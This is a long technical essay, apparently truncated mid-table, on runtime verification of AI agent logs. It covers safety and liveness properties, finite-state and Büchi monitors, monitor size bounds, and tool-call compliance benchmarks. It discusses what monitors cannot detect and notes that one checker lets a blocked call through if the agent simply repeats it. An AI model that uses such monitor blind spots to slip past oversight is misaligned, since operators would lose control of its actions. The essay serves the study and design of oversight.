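# What finite-state monitors can decide about the endless traces of AI agents, and what changes when an agent's memory is unbounded

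## Traces, properties and finite-state monitors

Runtime verification checks a system against a rule while the system runs. Its basic instrument is the monitor, which *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines as a device that reads a finite trace and returns a verdict. Leucker and Schallhart had car electronics, power plants and web services in mind. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI agents, meaning language models that act by calling software tools. *AgentLTL* (2026), for instance, treats tool calls as typed events and checks their order against temporal rules.

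A finite-state monitor, the simplest kind, has a fixed number of internal states, so its memory does not grow with the length of the run. An agent may run for months with no planned end, which raises the question of how much a monitor with fixed memory can establish about endless behaviour.

### The office agent and its traces

Suppose a clerical agent answers requests from staff, looks up records, deletes files, issues refunds and pays suppliers, and a manager approves some of these actions. Its log uses seven event names: *request*, *answer*, *approve*, *delete*, *refund*, *look up* and *pay*. The log lists events in a single order, with exactly one event at each position.

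The alphabet, Σ, is the set of event names. A trace is an infinite sequence of events from Σ. A prefix is a finite initial part of a trace, such as *request, look up, answer*, and is all that anyone can have observed at any time.

A log is finite, but we model it as the start of an infinite trace. Some versions of temporal logic instead treat the log as a complete finite sequence. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that this is the wrong model for monitoring, because the behaviour continues after the observation stops. Suppose a request arrives at 11:59 and someone inspects the log at noon. Treating the log as complete would mean that the request never got an answer, whereas treating it as a prefix allows for an answer at 12:01.

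Some agents do stop. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the trace of a terminating program infinite by repeating its final state forever, and the office log can be extended in the same way with an extra event, *idle*. A monitor can then assume that another event always comes. If traces can end at any point, Amjad and colleagues note, a monitor is sure to reach a verdict only on trivial rules, which either every trace keeps or none does. If all traces are infinite, it is also sure to reach a verdict on some other rules, such as "the first event is a request", which it can decide after one event.

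### Properties, prefixes and verdicts

A property is the set of infinite traces that follow a given rule. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, distinguishes a property from a specification, which is the text or formula that describes it. The distinction matters because the same English rule can describe different sets of traces. "Delete nothing without approval" could require a separate approval for each deletion or a single approval that covers all later deletions.

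Take a property P and a prefix u. The verdict on u depends on what can still follow:

- "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of u gives a trace in P;
- "violated" if no infinite continuation of u gives a trace in P;
- "unknown" in every other case.

A prefix with the verdict "satisfied" is a good prefix, and one with the verdict "violated" is a bad prefix. Either verdict is final, because every trace that begins with a longer prefix also begins with the shorter one. The whole trace always either keeps the rule or breaks it, and "unknown" means that the prefix does not yet determine which.

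Leucker and Schallhart require a monitor to be impartial and anticipatory. An impartial monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation could still overturn it. An anticipatory monitor gives its verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one, which is harder to achieve. For example, every trace satisfies the rule "the second event is a refund or the second event is not a refund", so an anticipatory monitor reports "satisfied" before any event occurs. Amjad and colleagues point out that a common technique, which rewrites the rule after each event into whatever remains to be shown, can reach such a verdict an event late unless it also recognises every formula that is true of all traces.

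Good and bad prefixes define the standard classes of rule. "The agent never issues a refund" is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, such as the one ending with the first refund. "The agent answers at least once" is a guarantee, or co-safety, property because every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, such as the one ending with the first answer. "The agent answers infinitely often" is a liveness property because no finite prefix can rule it out; the agent may start answering again however long it has been silent.

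The classes overlap. "The agent answers at least once" is a guarantee and also a liveness property, because an answer can still come after any prefix. "The first event is a request" is both a safety property and a guarantee, but it is not a liveness property, because a log that opens with a payment violates it however the log continues.

### From Lamport's distinction to the formal definitions

The distinction between safety and liveness comes from work on proving programs correct. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) studied programs whose processes run side by side, such as a producer that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. A safety property, in Lamport's informal wording, states that something will not happen, for example that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must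 happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) explained that earlier proof methods were used to establish whether a program stops and whether its result is then correct. Few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to stop, so both questions needed a more general form.

Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. Write Σ^ω for the set of infinite traces, Σ* for the set of finite prefixes, and σ[..i] for the first i events of σ. In this notation their definitions are:

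- P is a safety property if, for every σ in Σ^ω that is not in P, there is some i ≥ 0 such that σ[..i]β is not in P for any β in Σ^ω.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α in Σ*, there is some β in Σ^ω such that αβ is in P.

When a safety property fails, the bad thing has happened by an identifiable point and nothing can undo it. The good thing in a liveness property can instead consist of infinitely many separate events, as in "answers infinitely often", so it need not happen at any one point.

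Alpern and Schneider defend their broad definition of liveness by arguing that any proposed liveness property it excludes is at least partly a safety property. If a property fails the definition, some prefix has no continuation in the property, and that prefix is itself an irremediable bad thing. They accept that nobody can prove such a definition correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" were never precise. Amjad and colleagues observe that guarantee could equally serve as the formal version of Lamport's "something must happen", and van Glabbeek has used it that way. The choice greatly affects monitoring, because a monitor can confirm from a finite prefix that the agent has answered once, but not that it will answer infinitely often.

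Under the 1985 definitions, the set of all traces is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a property that is both cannot be violated. Many rules are neither, but each is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

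Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977. Its most common form for rules about traces is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and a trace satisfies a rule if the rule's formula is true at the first position. An event's name is a formula that is true wherever that event occurs, and ¬ means "not".

| Operator | True at a position when | Example |
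|---|---|---|
| next, X φ | φ is true at the following position | X answer: the next event is an answer |
| until, φ U ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every position from now until then | ¬delete U approve: an approval comes, and no deletion comes before it |
| eventually, F φ | φ is true now or later | F answer: an answer comes |
| always, G φ | φ is true now and at every later position | G ¬refund: no refund ever comes |
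| weak until, φ W ψ | φ U ψ is true, or φ stays true for ever | ¬delete W approve: no deletion comes before the first approval, if there is one |
| previous, Y φ | there is a position just before this one, and φ is true there | Y approve: the last event was an approval |
| since, φ S ψ | ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every position after that | ¬delete S approve: an approval has come, and no deletion since |

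Until is enough to define eventually (F) and always (G). F φ means "true until φ", and G φ means "not eventually not φ". The order of nested operators matters. G F answer means that every position has an answer at or after it, so answers occur infinitely often. F G answer means that from some point on, every entry in the log is an answer.

Replacing until with weak until in the rule ¬delete U approve changes the rule's class. An agent that deletes before any approval violates the rule, and its trace up to the deletion is a bad prefix. An agent that looks up records forever, without any approval or deletion, also violates the rule, but no prefix of its trace is bad. The rule is therefore neither a safety property nor a liveness property, which agrees with Tripakis (2019), who calls until a mix of the two in *Formal Specification*. It is a guarantee property, because the first approval in any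 trace that satisfies it ensures that the rule holds, whatever follows. With weak until, the endless look-ups are acceptable and the rule is a safety property.

### A finite-state monitor and a Büchi automaton

A monitor for ¬delete U approve has three states. It starts in a waiting state with the output "unknown". An *approve* sends it to a state with the output "satisfied", a *delete* sends it to a state with the output "violated", and it never leaves either of them. Every other event leaves it waiting. Its outputs on the prefix *request, look up, approve, delete* are unknown, unknown, satisfied, satisfied. The final deletion changes nothing, because the rule concerns only what precedes the first approval. If the trace consists of endless look-ups, it breaks the rule, but the output correctly stays "unknown" forever, because an approval could still come after any number of look-ups.

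Leucker and Schallhart describe a construction that turns any LTL formula into a deterministic finite-state machine with these three outputs. Standard minimisation then gives the smallest such machine, which satisfies both impartiality and anticipation.

An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects a finite sequence by the state it ends in. An infinite trace has no end, so a Büchi automaton, which also has finitely many states, accepts a trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for G F answer. The automaton moves to the accepting state on every *answer* and to the other state on every other event. If requests and answers alternate forever, it visits the accepting state infinitely often. If the agent answers a thousand times and then only looks things up, the visits stop and the automaton rejects the trace.

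*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to recognize safety and liveness properties from the structure of a deterministic Büchi automaton, which has at most one run on each trace. The automaton defines a safety property if every cycle passes through an accepting state, because a trace can then fail only by reaching an event for which the current state has no transition. It defines a liveness property if every state has a transition for every event and a path to an accepting state, because every prefix can then be extended to an accepted trace. The two-state automaton for G F answer meets this liveness condition.

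Some properties require a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace is accepting. One example is "refunds occur only finitely often". A nondeterministic automaton can guess that the last refund has passed and reject on that run if another comes. If a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces with finitely many refunds, it would eventually visit an accepting state when given only look-ups, because a trace of look-ups alone satisfies the property. After one refund and enough further look-ups, it would visit an accepting state again, because the trace would still have finitely many refunds. Repeating this step forever gives a trace with infinitely many refunds that the automaton accepts, which is a contradiction.

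Büchi automata define exactly the ω-regular properties, which include everything that LTL can express and more. For example, "every second event is an answer, whatever comes in between" has a small Büchi automaton but no LTL formula.

### Three meanings of "decide"

To say that a finite automaton can decide a rule may mean any of three things.

Deciding a property may mean giving a verdict on a trace while it is still running. For any ω-regular property, a finite automaton with three outputs can report each final verdict at the earliest prefix that justifies it.

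Deciding a property may mean defining exactly the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. A Büchi automaton does this for any ω-regular property, but its acceptance test applies to the whole trace, so it gives no answer at any finite point.

It may also mean proving in advance that a system keeps the rule, meaning that every trace it can produce lies in the property. For a system with finitely many states, model checking does this by combining a model of the system with an automaton that accepts violating traces, then searching for a trace that both allow.

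The property G F answer, which holds when the agent answers infinitely often, shows how the three differ. A two-state automaton defines it exactly, but a monitor for it outputs "unknown" forever, because any prefix could continue into a trace that satisfies the property or one that violates it. If the office agent were a fixed script that cycled through *request, look up, answer*, we could prove before running it that it answers infinitely often. That proof would cover every run of the script, whereas a monitor checks only the run it observes. But the monitor checks the real system, which, as Leucker and Schallhart warn, may behave slightly differently from its model.

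The term "monitorable" exists because of rules such as G F answer. A property is monitorable if a final verdict remains possible after every prefix, though weaker and stronger definitions exist. Work on language models uses "monitorability" differently, to mean whether an overseer can detect dangerous actions from a model's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) use the word in this sense.

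### What reaches the monitor

A monitor in the runtime-verification sense works from recorded events and has no access to the agent's internal state. This makes it usable on systems whose workings nobody can inspect, but it also limits what we can conclude from a log. If a finite-state system returns to the same internal state, it can repeat that loop forever. Leucker and Schallhart note that repeated observations do not prove this, because observations usually show only part of the state. For example, a thousand rounds of *request, look up* with no answer do not show that the agent is stuck.

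The choice of events also limits which rules a monitor can check. If the log records *delete* without a file name, no monitor can tell whether the manager approved the deletion of that file. A deletion that the agent plans but never carries out leaves no event. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) asks whether the attack traces recorded in existing agent-security benchmarks contain enough information to evaluate rules that span several steps.

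## Never delete without a fresh approval: a safety rule

Suppose the manager wants a separate approval for every deletion. Then each deletion must have an earlier approval, with no other deletion between the two. In temporal logic this rule is G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)), where the arrow means "if … then".

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a similar rule as typical of an agent's obligations, in which an irreversible action on any object requires prior approval for that object. A monitor must store data to match approvals to particular objects. The simpler rule in this section depends only on event names, and a monitor with three states can check it.

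### The three-state monitor

| State | on *approve* | on *delete* | on any other event | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unapproved (start) | approved | violated | unapproved | unknown |
| approved | approved | unapproved | approved | unknown |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

On the prefix *approve, delete, delete*, the monitor moves to approved, back to unapproved and then to violated, so its outputs are unknown, unknown, violated. The first deletion uses up the approval, so the second has none. A repeated approval changes nothing, so *approve, approve, delete, delete* is also a violation. If the manager could save up approvals for later, the monitor would have to count them, and no fixed number of states would be enough.

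This monitor can never output "satisfied". From either of its first two states, two deletions in a row violate the rule, so the rule has no good prefixes, and the output is still "unknown" even after a year without an unapproved deletion.

If the monitor outputs "unknown" forever, the trace still keeps the rule, because every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, which the monitor would have reported. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart make this point for safety properties in general in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. The same reasoning fails for ¬delete U approve, because a trace of endless look-ups breaks that rule and the monitor still outputs only "unknown".

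### When finite memory is enough

A set of finite sequences is regular if an ordinary finite automaton accepts exactly those sequences. Some finite-state monitor catches every violation of a safety rule as soon as the violation becomes inevitable if and only if the rule's set of bad prefixes is regular.

If a finite-state monitor outputs "violated" on exactly the bad prefixes, we can make its "violated" states accepting to get a finite automaton for the bad prefixes. Conversely, if the set of bad prefixes is regular, some deterministic finite automaton accepts it. We get a monitor by having the accepting states output "violated" and the others "unknown". A state that cannot reach any accepting state can output "satisfied" instead, so recognising good prefixes takes no extra memory.

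A monitor that only has to catch some violations can be much smaller. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz give an example in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, restated here for an agent whose only events are look-ups and approvals. The rule is that the log must open with exactly n look-ups and then an approval, and two approvals must never come in a row. A monitor with three states can detect two approvals in a row, whatever n is, and it never raises a false alarm. But it misses a log that opens with n + 1 look-ups, which has already broken the rule. Any deterministic Büchi automaton that defines the rule exactly needs more than n states.

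The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result about finite automata, shows how many states an exact monitor needs. Two prefixes u and v need different states if some finite continuation w separates them, meaning that exactly one of uw and vw is a bad prefix. A monitor that reached the same state after u and v would give the same output for uw and vw, and one of those outputs would be wrong. Prefixes that no continuation separates form a class and can share a state. The set of bad prefixes is regular exactly when there are finitely many classes, and the smallest monitor has one state for each class.

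The three-state monitor is the smallest possible for the deletion rule, because the empty prefix, *approve* and *delete* all need different states. The continuation *delete* separates the first two, since *delete* alone is bad and *approve, delete* is not. The prefix *delete* is already bad, so the empty continuation separates it from the other two. Every other prefix behaves like one of these three, so no more states are needed. If each approval instead allowed up to k deletions, the smallest monitor would have k + 2 states, one for each number of deletions left from 0 to k and one for bad prefixes. Two prefixes with different numbers of deletions left need different states because a run of deletions longer than the smaller number, but no longer than the larger, breaks the rule after only one of them.

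Diekert and colleagues extend the test to all properties by grouping prefixes that allow the same infinite continuations. If a Büchi automaton with n states defines the property, there are at most 2ⁿ classes. Outside safety, however, a property with few classes is not necessarily easy to define. The property G F answer has a single class, because no prefix affects whether answers come infinitely often, but a Büchi automaton for it needs two states.

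### From a formula to a monitor

Working out the classes by hand is practical for one short rule. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that works for any LTL formula φ. Their version of LTL has only future operators, so we rewrite the deletion rule as

(¬delete W approve) ∧ G(delete → X(¬delete W approve)).

An approval must come before the first deletion, and a new approval must come between each deletion and the next. The procedure then has six steps.

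1. Translate φ and its negation ¬φ into two Büchi automata. The first accepts the traces that keep the rule and the second accepts those that break it. Negating the formula avoids the much harder job of complementing an automaton.
2. Test each state for emptiness, by asking whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace from there. It does if the state can reach a cycle that contains an accepting state, which a graph search can establish in linear time.
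3. Treat both as automata on finite prefixes, with the states that passed the test as the accepting ones. The first now accepts a prefix if some continuation keeps the rule, and the second accepts it if some continuation breaks the rule.
4. Determinise both. Each state of the new automaton is the set of states that the old one could be in after the same prefix.
5. Combine the two into a product, which runs them side by side. The output is "violated" if the first automaton rejects the prefix, "satisfied" if the second rejects it, and "unknown" if both accept.
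6. Minimise the product by merging states that no continuation separates.

For the deletion rule, the automaton for φ can have two states, unapproved and approved. Both are accepting, and the unapproved state has no transition for a deletion. The automaton for ¬φ has the same two states, but neither is accepting. It also has a third state, which is accepting, and which it enters on an unapproved deletion and never leaves. Every state passes the emptiness test, because at most two deletions take the automaton for ¬φ from any state to its accepting state. Both automata are already deterministic, and their product has only three reachable states, the ones in the table. The automaton for ¬φ accepts every prefix, so the monitor never outputs "satisfied".

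### How large the monitor can get

The translation in step 1 and the determinisation in step 4 can each cause exponential growth, so a formula of length n can produce a monitor with 2^(2^O(n)) states. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) proved in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* that, for some safety formulas, any automaton that recognises all the bad prefixes needs at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)) states.

Their proof uses a rule that we can adapt to an agent that writes n-bit record numbers into its log one bit at a time. After the first payment, the next n events must spell out a record number that has not appeared before. A formula of length about n² expresses this rule, which accounts for the square root in the bound. The monitor must track which of the 2ⁿ possible numbers have appeared, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. No two sets can share a state, by the Myhill–Nerode test, because a payment followed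 by a number in only one of them breaks the rule for that set but not for the other. Five-bit numbers therefore need more than four billion states.

Rules written for real systems seem to be much easier. Bauer and colleagues ran their procedure on 97 LTL formulas from a survey of specifications in use. For 43 of them, it produced a one-state monitor that always outputs "unknown". The other 54 monitors had roughly as many states as their formulas had symbols, and each was smaller than the two Büchi automata it was built from. They attribute the small sizes to the formulas in the survey, so the result may not carry over to a long policy that joins many rules into one formula. Where a deterministic monitor would be too large, they suggest storing the nondeterministic automata and updating the set of possible states after each event. This avoids the second exponential increase in size that comes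 from building the deterministic monitor in advance.

### Bad prefixes and informative prefixes

Part of the complexity comes from having to detect every bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if it contains everything needed to show the violation. To check this, we start with ¬φ at the first event and work forward. At each event, we split what must be shown into a part for that event and a part for the events after it. The prefix is informative if we can choose the splits so that nothing remains to be shown after its last event.

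Bauer and colleagues illustrate the difference with equivalent formulas, adapted here to mean "no refund ever". In these formulas, "false" stands for a condition that no event can meet.

| Formula | When the prefix becomes informative | Kupferman and Vardi's term |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬refund | at the first refund | intentionally safe |
| G(¬refund ∨ X false) | one event after the first refund | accidentally safe |
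| G(¬refund ∨ F false) | never | pathologically safe |

All three formulas have the same bad prefixes, and the first refund completes one. The second formula permits a refund only if something impossible happens next, and the third only if something impossible happens eventually. Kupferman and Vardi expect such formulas to be rare because they contain redundancy. But separate rules can combine to the same effect. If one rule requires an answer immediately after every refund and another requires a payment, together they forbid refunds, because the next event can't be both. A checker that looks only for informative prefixes would detect the violation one event too late, when one of the two rules fails.

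A nondeterministic automaton for the informative prefixes needs at most exponentially many states, while one for all the bad prefixes can need doubly exponentially many. Kupferman and Vardi, who want to prove systems correct in advance, argue that catching at least one bad prefix of every violating trace brings almost all the practical benefit. Bauer and colleagues disagree about monitoring. They want the earliest possible report without users having to rewrite their formulas by hand, although they concede that a verdict on an uninformative prefix may be harder to understand. Their case is strong for agents whose actions nobody can undo, since a report one event late may arrive after the money has gone. The deletion rule does not have this problem, because an unapproved deletion contradicts the rule's formula at once.

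### Rewriting the formula after each event

Formula progression rewrites the rule after each event, without building an automaton in advance. An event's name becomes true or false, X ψ becomes ψ, and G ψ stays, together with whatever ψ now requires of later events. The formula ¬delete W approve becomes true on an approval, becomes false on a deletion and otherwise stays the same.

The deletion rule is N ∧ R, where N is ¬delete W approve and R is G(delete → X N). An approval satisfies N, leaving only R. A deletion then restores N ∧ R, and a second deletion without a new approval makes N, and therefore the whole formula, false. Only three formulas arise, N ∧ R, R and false, which correspond to the states unapproved, approved and violated.

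We kept the formulas this short by simplifying after each event. Without simplification, each step can double the formula's length. The verdicts also depend on the simplifier, which must recognise every formula that holds on all traces and, as Amjad and colleagues show, reduce every formula that holds on none to false. On G(¬refund ∨ F false), a weaker simplifier would keep F false forever after the first refund and never report the violation. One complete method is to translate the current formula and its negation into Büchi automata and test them for emptiness, but this requires much of the work that progression was meant to avoid.

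*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off by comparing three monitors. The first uses progression, checking after each event whether some continuation can still satisfy the remaining formula and whether some continuation can still violate it. The second builds a deterministic automaton first. The third starts with progression and switches to the automaton once it is ready. The tests used 4,471 formula-trace pairs from a competition for synthesis tools and 3,637 from business process event logs, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair.

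Progression completed 18% more of the tests than the automaton method, and the combined method completed about 30% more. When both basic methods finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast. Its failures usually came while it was building the automaton, especially for the business-process formulas, which each joined many constraints. The gap was wider for formulas with arithmetic, where progression completed 32 of 36 tests and the automaton method completed 19.

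Building the automaton for a single rule, such as the deletion rule, is trivial. A slow construction may be acceptable for a large policy, because the operator builds the automaton once and uses it for thousands of runs. Giving each rule its own small monitor would take even less computation, but separate monitors would not detect conflicts between rules, such as the two incompatible demands on refunds, until a run violated one of the rules.

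### Checking the traces of tool-using agents

*AgentLTL* records the name, arguments, result and position of each tool call an agent makes, and evaluates temporal formulas over the list of calls. Its language has temporal operators and built-in conditions on which tools the agent called, in what order, how often and with what arguments. A procedure is a set of weighted rules in this language, and an agent's compliance score is the weight of the rules it followed divided by the total weight.

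The ready-made condition "approve before delete" compares only the first call to each tool, so it accepts *approve, delete, delete*. Requiring the second approval to come before the second deletion rejects that trace but still accepts *approve, approve, delete, delete*. Requiring a fresh approval for each deletion takes the temporal operators or a custom condition.

For the experiments, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 workflow templates with loops, branches and lists of items to process, each at five levels of difficulty. The tools perform simple integer arithmetic and have meaningless names, so a model has to follow the procedure rather than rely on what it already knows. For each task, a program runs the procedure correctly, in 2 to 50 calls, and derives the rules from that run. The rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight. Seven models each made 360 runs in each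 of three settings. In the baseline, the system scored each run only after it ended. In another setting, it checked each call in advance, blocked violations and warned the agent, but let a blocked call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged.

| Model | Checks of overall order passed | Correct answers | Compliance, baseline | Compliance, block and warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 |
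| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 |

The first two columns of figures come from the baseline setting. Of the six groups of rules, every model did worst on overall order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks of overall order, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model followed the procedure. The third setting ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule, and some models did worse there than with no intervention. Kimi-K2.6, for example, fell from 0.831 to 0.724.

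Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simpler tasks, with compliance making up half of the reward. On the full benchmark, the model's compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%, while its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

We can't infer from these figures how often the same models would delete a file without approval, because the benchmark's rules come from a single reference run and prescribe almost every call, whereas the deletion rule leaves the agent free to do anything else in any order. A weighted score can also be high despite a serious breach. In one of the paper's worked examples, the weights add up to 46.5, so an agent that broke one rule of weight 3 would still score about 0.94.

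The compliance score applies to finite, completed traces, which changes what the rules mean. If a run ends without an unapproved deletion, the checker can report that the agent kept the rule, because no later deletion can break it. The three-state monitor can never report this about an agent that keeps running. Winkler and colleagues distinguish the two situations with four verdicts. For the trace *approve, delete, delete*, the verdict on the deletion rule is "currently satisfied" after each of the first two actions and "permanently violated" after the third.

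In *AgentLTL*, X ψ is false at the last call because there is no next call. A run that ended with a properly approved deletion would therefore violate the future-time formula for the deletion rule if we left it unchanged. Replacing X with ¬X¬ fixes this because ¬X¬ψ is true at the last call.

When *AgentLTL* checks calls in advance, it enforces only rules that have bad prefixes. The deletion rule is one of these, but a rule that something must eventually happen can be checked only after the run ends. *MENTOR* (2026) also checks LTL rules on the order of tool calls before each call. It makes the end of a task an explicit call named *done* and blocks that call while the task is incomplete.

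The log of an agent that runs indefinitely has no end, so someone has to choose where to cut it for checking. If the cut falls between an approval and the deletion it covers, the second part contains the deletion but not the approval, and a monitor that restarts from its initial state there will report a violation that never happened. Carrying the monitor's current state across the cut prevents this false alarm.

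## Every request is eventually answered: a liveness rule

Staff who send the office agent a request want to know that an answer will come. As a rule about traces, this is written G(request → F answer). One answer settles every request pending at that point, as when the agent replies once to a batch of messages. The rule sets no time limit, so an agent that answers after a million look-ups still satisfies it. The agent breaks the rule only if it leaves at least one request unanswered forever.

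### Why no monitor can give a verdict

A monitor's only correct output for this rule is "unknown" at every point, because any finite prefix u can continue into a trace that satisfies the rule or one that violates it. If only answers follow u, every request in u has an answer after it and no new requests arrive, so the trace satisfies the rule. If only requests follow u, none of them is ever answered, so the trace violates the rule. The first trace rules out the verdict "violated" on u, and the second rules out "satisfied".

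This proof assumes nothing about the monitor's memory. Even a monitor with the whole log stored and unlimited computing time would give the same output on both traces up to the end of u, because they are identical until then. Whether the rule holds depends on events that have not happened yet. Knowledge of the agent would help if it ruled out one of the two continuations, but the monitor reads only the log.

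Every prefix is therefore ugly, and the rule is not monitorable. The rule has no bad prefixes because it is a liveness property. Some liveness properties, such as "the agent answers at least once", still have good prefixes. The request rule has none, because its negation, "some request never gets an answer", is also a liveness property, and a good prefix for a rule is a bad prefix for its negation. In general, a rule allows no verdict on any prefix exactly when both the rule and its negation are liveness properties. For such a rule, the procedure of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart produces a monitor with a single state.

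### Two states define the rule exactly

A Büchi automaton for the rule needs only two states, settled and pending, and only settled is accepting. The automaton starts in settled, moves to pending on a request and returns to settled on an answer. Other events don't change its state. If a trace satisfies the rule, every stay in pending ends with an answer, so the automaton visits settled infinitely often. If a trace breaks the rule, some request is never answered, and the automaton stays in pending from that request on.

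Alpern and Schneider give an automaton of the same shape for starvation freedom, the rule that a process that asks to enter its critical section eventually gets in. A critical section is a stretch of code that only one process may run at a time. They point out that a process in such a protocol makes a single request for each entry, so they did not have to decide whether one answer can settle several requests.

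The size of an automaton is a poor guide to how hard a rule is to monitor. The rule about five-bit record numbers needs a monitor with more than four billion states, but that monitor catches every violation. No monitor catches any violation of the request rule, even though two states are enough to define it. If we run the two-state automaton alongside the agent, its current state still shows whether a request is pending, which a manager may well want to know. Some monitors base provisional verdicts on such information.

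### Every property combines safety and liveness

Many rules are partly like the deletion rule and partly like the request rule. Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof used a topology in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) gives a shorter proof, which we can restate in terms of bad prefixes.

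For a property P, let the closure cl(P) be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside cl(P).

1. P is contained in cl(P). Every prefix of a trace in P has a continuation in P, namely the trace itself, so none of these prefixes is bad.
2. cl(P) is a safety property. A trace outside cl(P) has a bad prefix, and every other trace that begins with that prefix is also outside cl(P).
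3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite prefix α. If some continuation of α gives a trace in P, that trace is in L. If none does, α is a bad prefix, so every trace that begins with α is outside cl(P) and therefore in L.
4. The intersection of cl(P) and L is P. A trace in L is either in P or outside cl(P), so a trace in both sets must be in P. Conversely, every trace in P is in both, by step 1 and the definition of L.

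The proof doesn't require P to be ω-regular, so the theorem also covers rules that no finite automaton can define. Amjad and colleagues gave a different proof, which starts from the prefixes that settle whether a trace has a property, and checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Manolios and Trefler illustrate closures with small examples by Martin Rem. In office terms, one example requires the log to start with a request and later contain some other event. Its closure requires only that the first event be a request, because a different event can still follow any number of requests.

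The closure has the same bad prefixes as P. If no continuation of u gives a trace in P, every trace that begins with u has a bad prefix and so lies outside cl(P). A monitor for cl(P) therefore reports every violation of P that any monitor could report, and just as early. For a liveness property, the closure is the set of all traces, so its monitor never reports a violation. The theorem splits the request rule into a safety part, which every trace satisfies, and a liveness part, which is the rule itself.

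### Splitting a mixed rule with an automaton

Suppose the manager wants every request answered and no payments while a request is pending. The rule is G(request → X(¬pay U answer)), and a deterministic Büchi automaton for it again has two states.

| State | on *request* | on *answer* | on *pay* | on any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| settled (start, accepting) | pending | settled | settled | settled |
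| pending | pending | settled | no transition | pending |

Alpern and Schneider's construction turns such an automaton into one for the safety part and one for the liveness part.

1. Delete every state from which the automaton cannot accept any trace. Here both states remain.
2. For the safety part, make all remaining states accepting. The automaton then rejects a trace only when it meets an event for which it has no transition. In the example, it accepts exactly the traces with no payment while a request is pending, which we can write as G(request → X(¬pay W answer)).
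3. For the liveness part, return to the result of step 1 and add an accepting trap state, which the automaton never leaves. Send every missing transition there. In the example, the automaton accepts a trace if every request gets an answer, or if the agent at some point pays while a request is pending.

If both automata accept a trace, no transition was ever missing, so the liveness automaton never entered the trap. It therefore visited the original accepting states infinitely often, which is the original acceptance condition.

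A trace with a forbidden payment satisfies the liveness part because the construction gives the largest set that works, which includes every trace that the safety part rejects. The plain request rule would work equally well as the liveness part and would be easier to read.

To check the safety part, a monitor needs a third state for violations. It can then catch every payment made while a request is pending, but it can't catch an agent that receives a request and then looks up records forever. The combined rule is still monitorable, because any prefix can be followed by a request and then a payment, which would break the rule.

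Alpern and Schneider apply the same split to total correctness, which requires a program that starts from a suitable state to stop with a correct result. The safety part is partial correctness, which requires that the program never stop with a wrong result, and the liveness part is termination. Both properties come from early work on program proofs.

Nondeterministic automata need more care, because one run can get stuck while another continues. In the automaton for "refunds occur only finitely often", a run gets stuck if it moves to the state that allows no more refunds before the last refund has occurred. If we sent that run to the trap, the automaton would accept traces with infinitely many refunds. Alpern and Schneider instead track the set of all states the automaton could be in, and enter the trap only when that set is empty. An automaton with n states can have up to 2ⁿ such sets.

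Alpern and Schneider wanted the split mainly because the two parts need different kinds of proof. A proof of the safety part shows that no step the program can take leads to a missing transition. A proof of the liveness part also needs a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, such as a natural number. Each step must lower this quantity while the automaton cycles among non-accepting states, and it must not reach zero until the automaton has left them. For the request rule, the quantity would be a number that falls with every event while a request is pending. Adding a deadline writes such a countdown into the rule.

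### Adding a deadline

Suppose an answer must be among the k events that follow each request. The rule is now G(request → (X answer ∨ XX answer ∨ … )), where the last of the k alternatives has k copies of X. Every violation contains a request followed by k events without an answer, which is a bad prefix, so this is a safety property.

| State | on *answer* | on any other event | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
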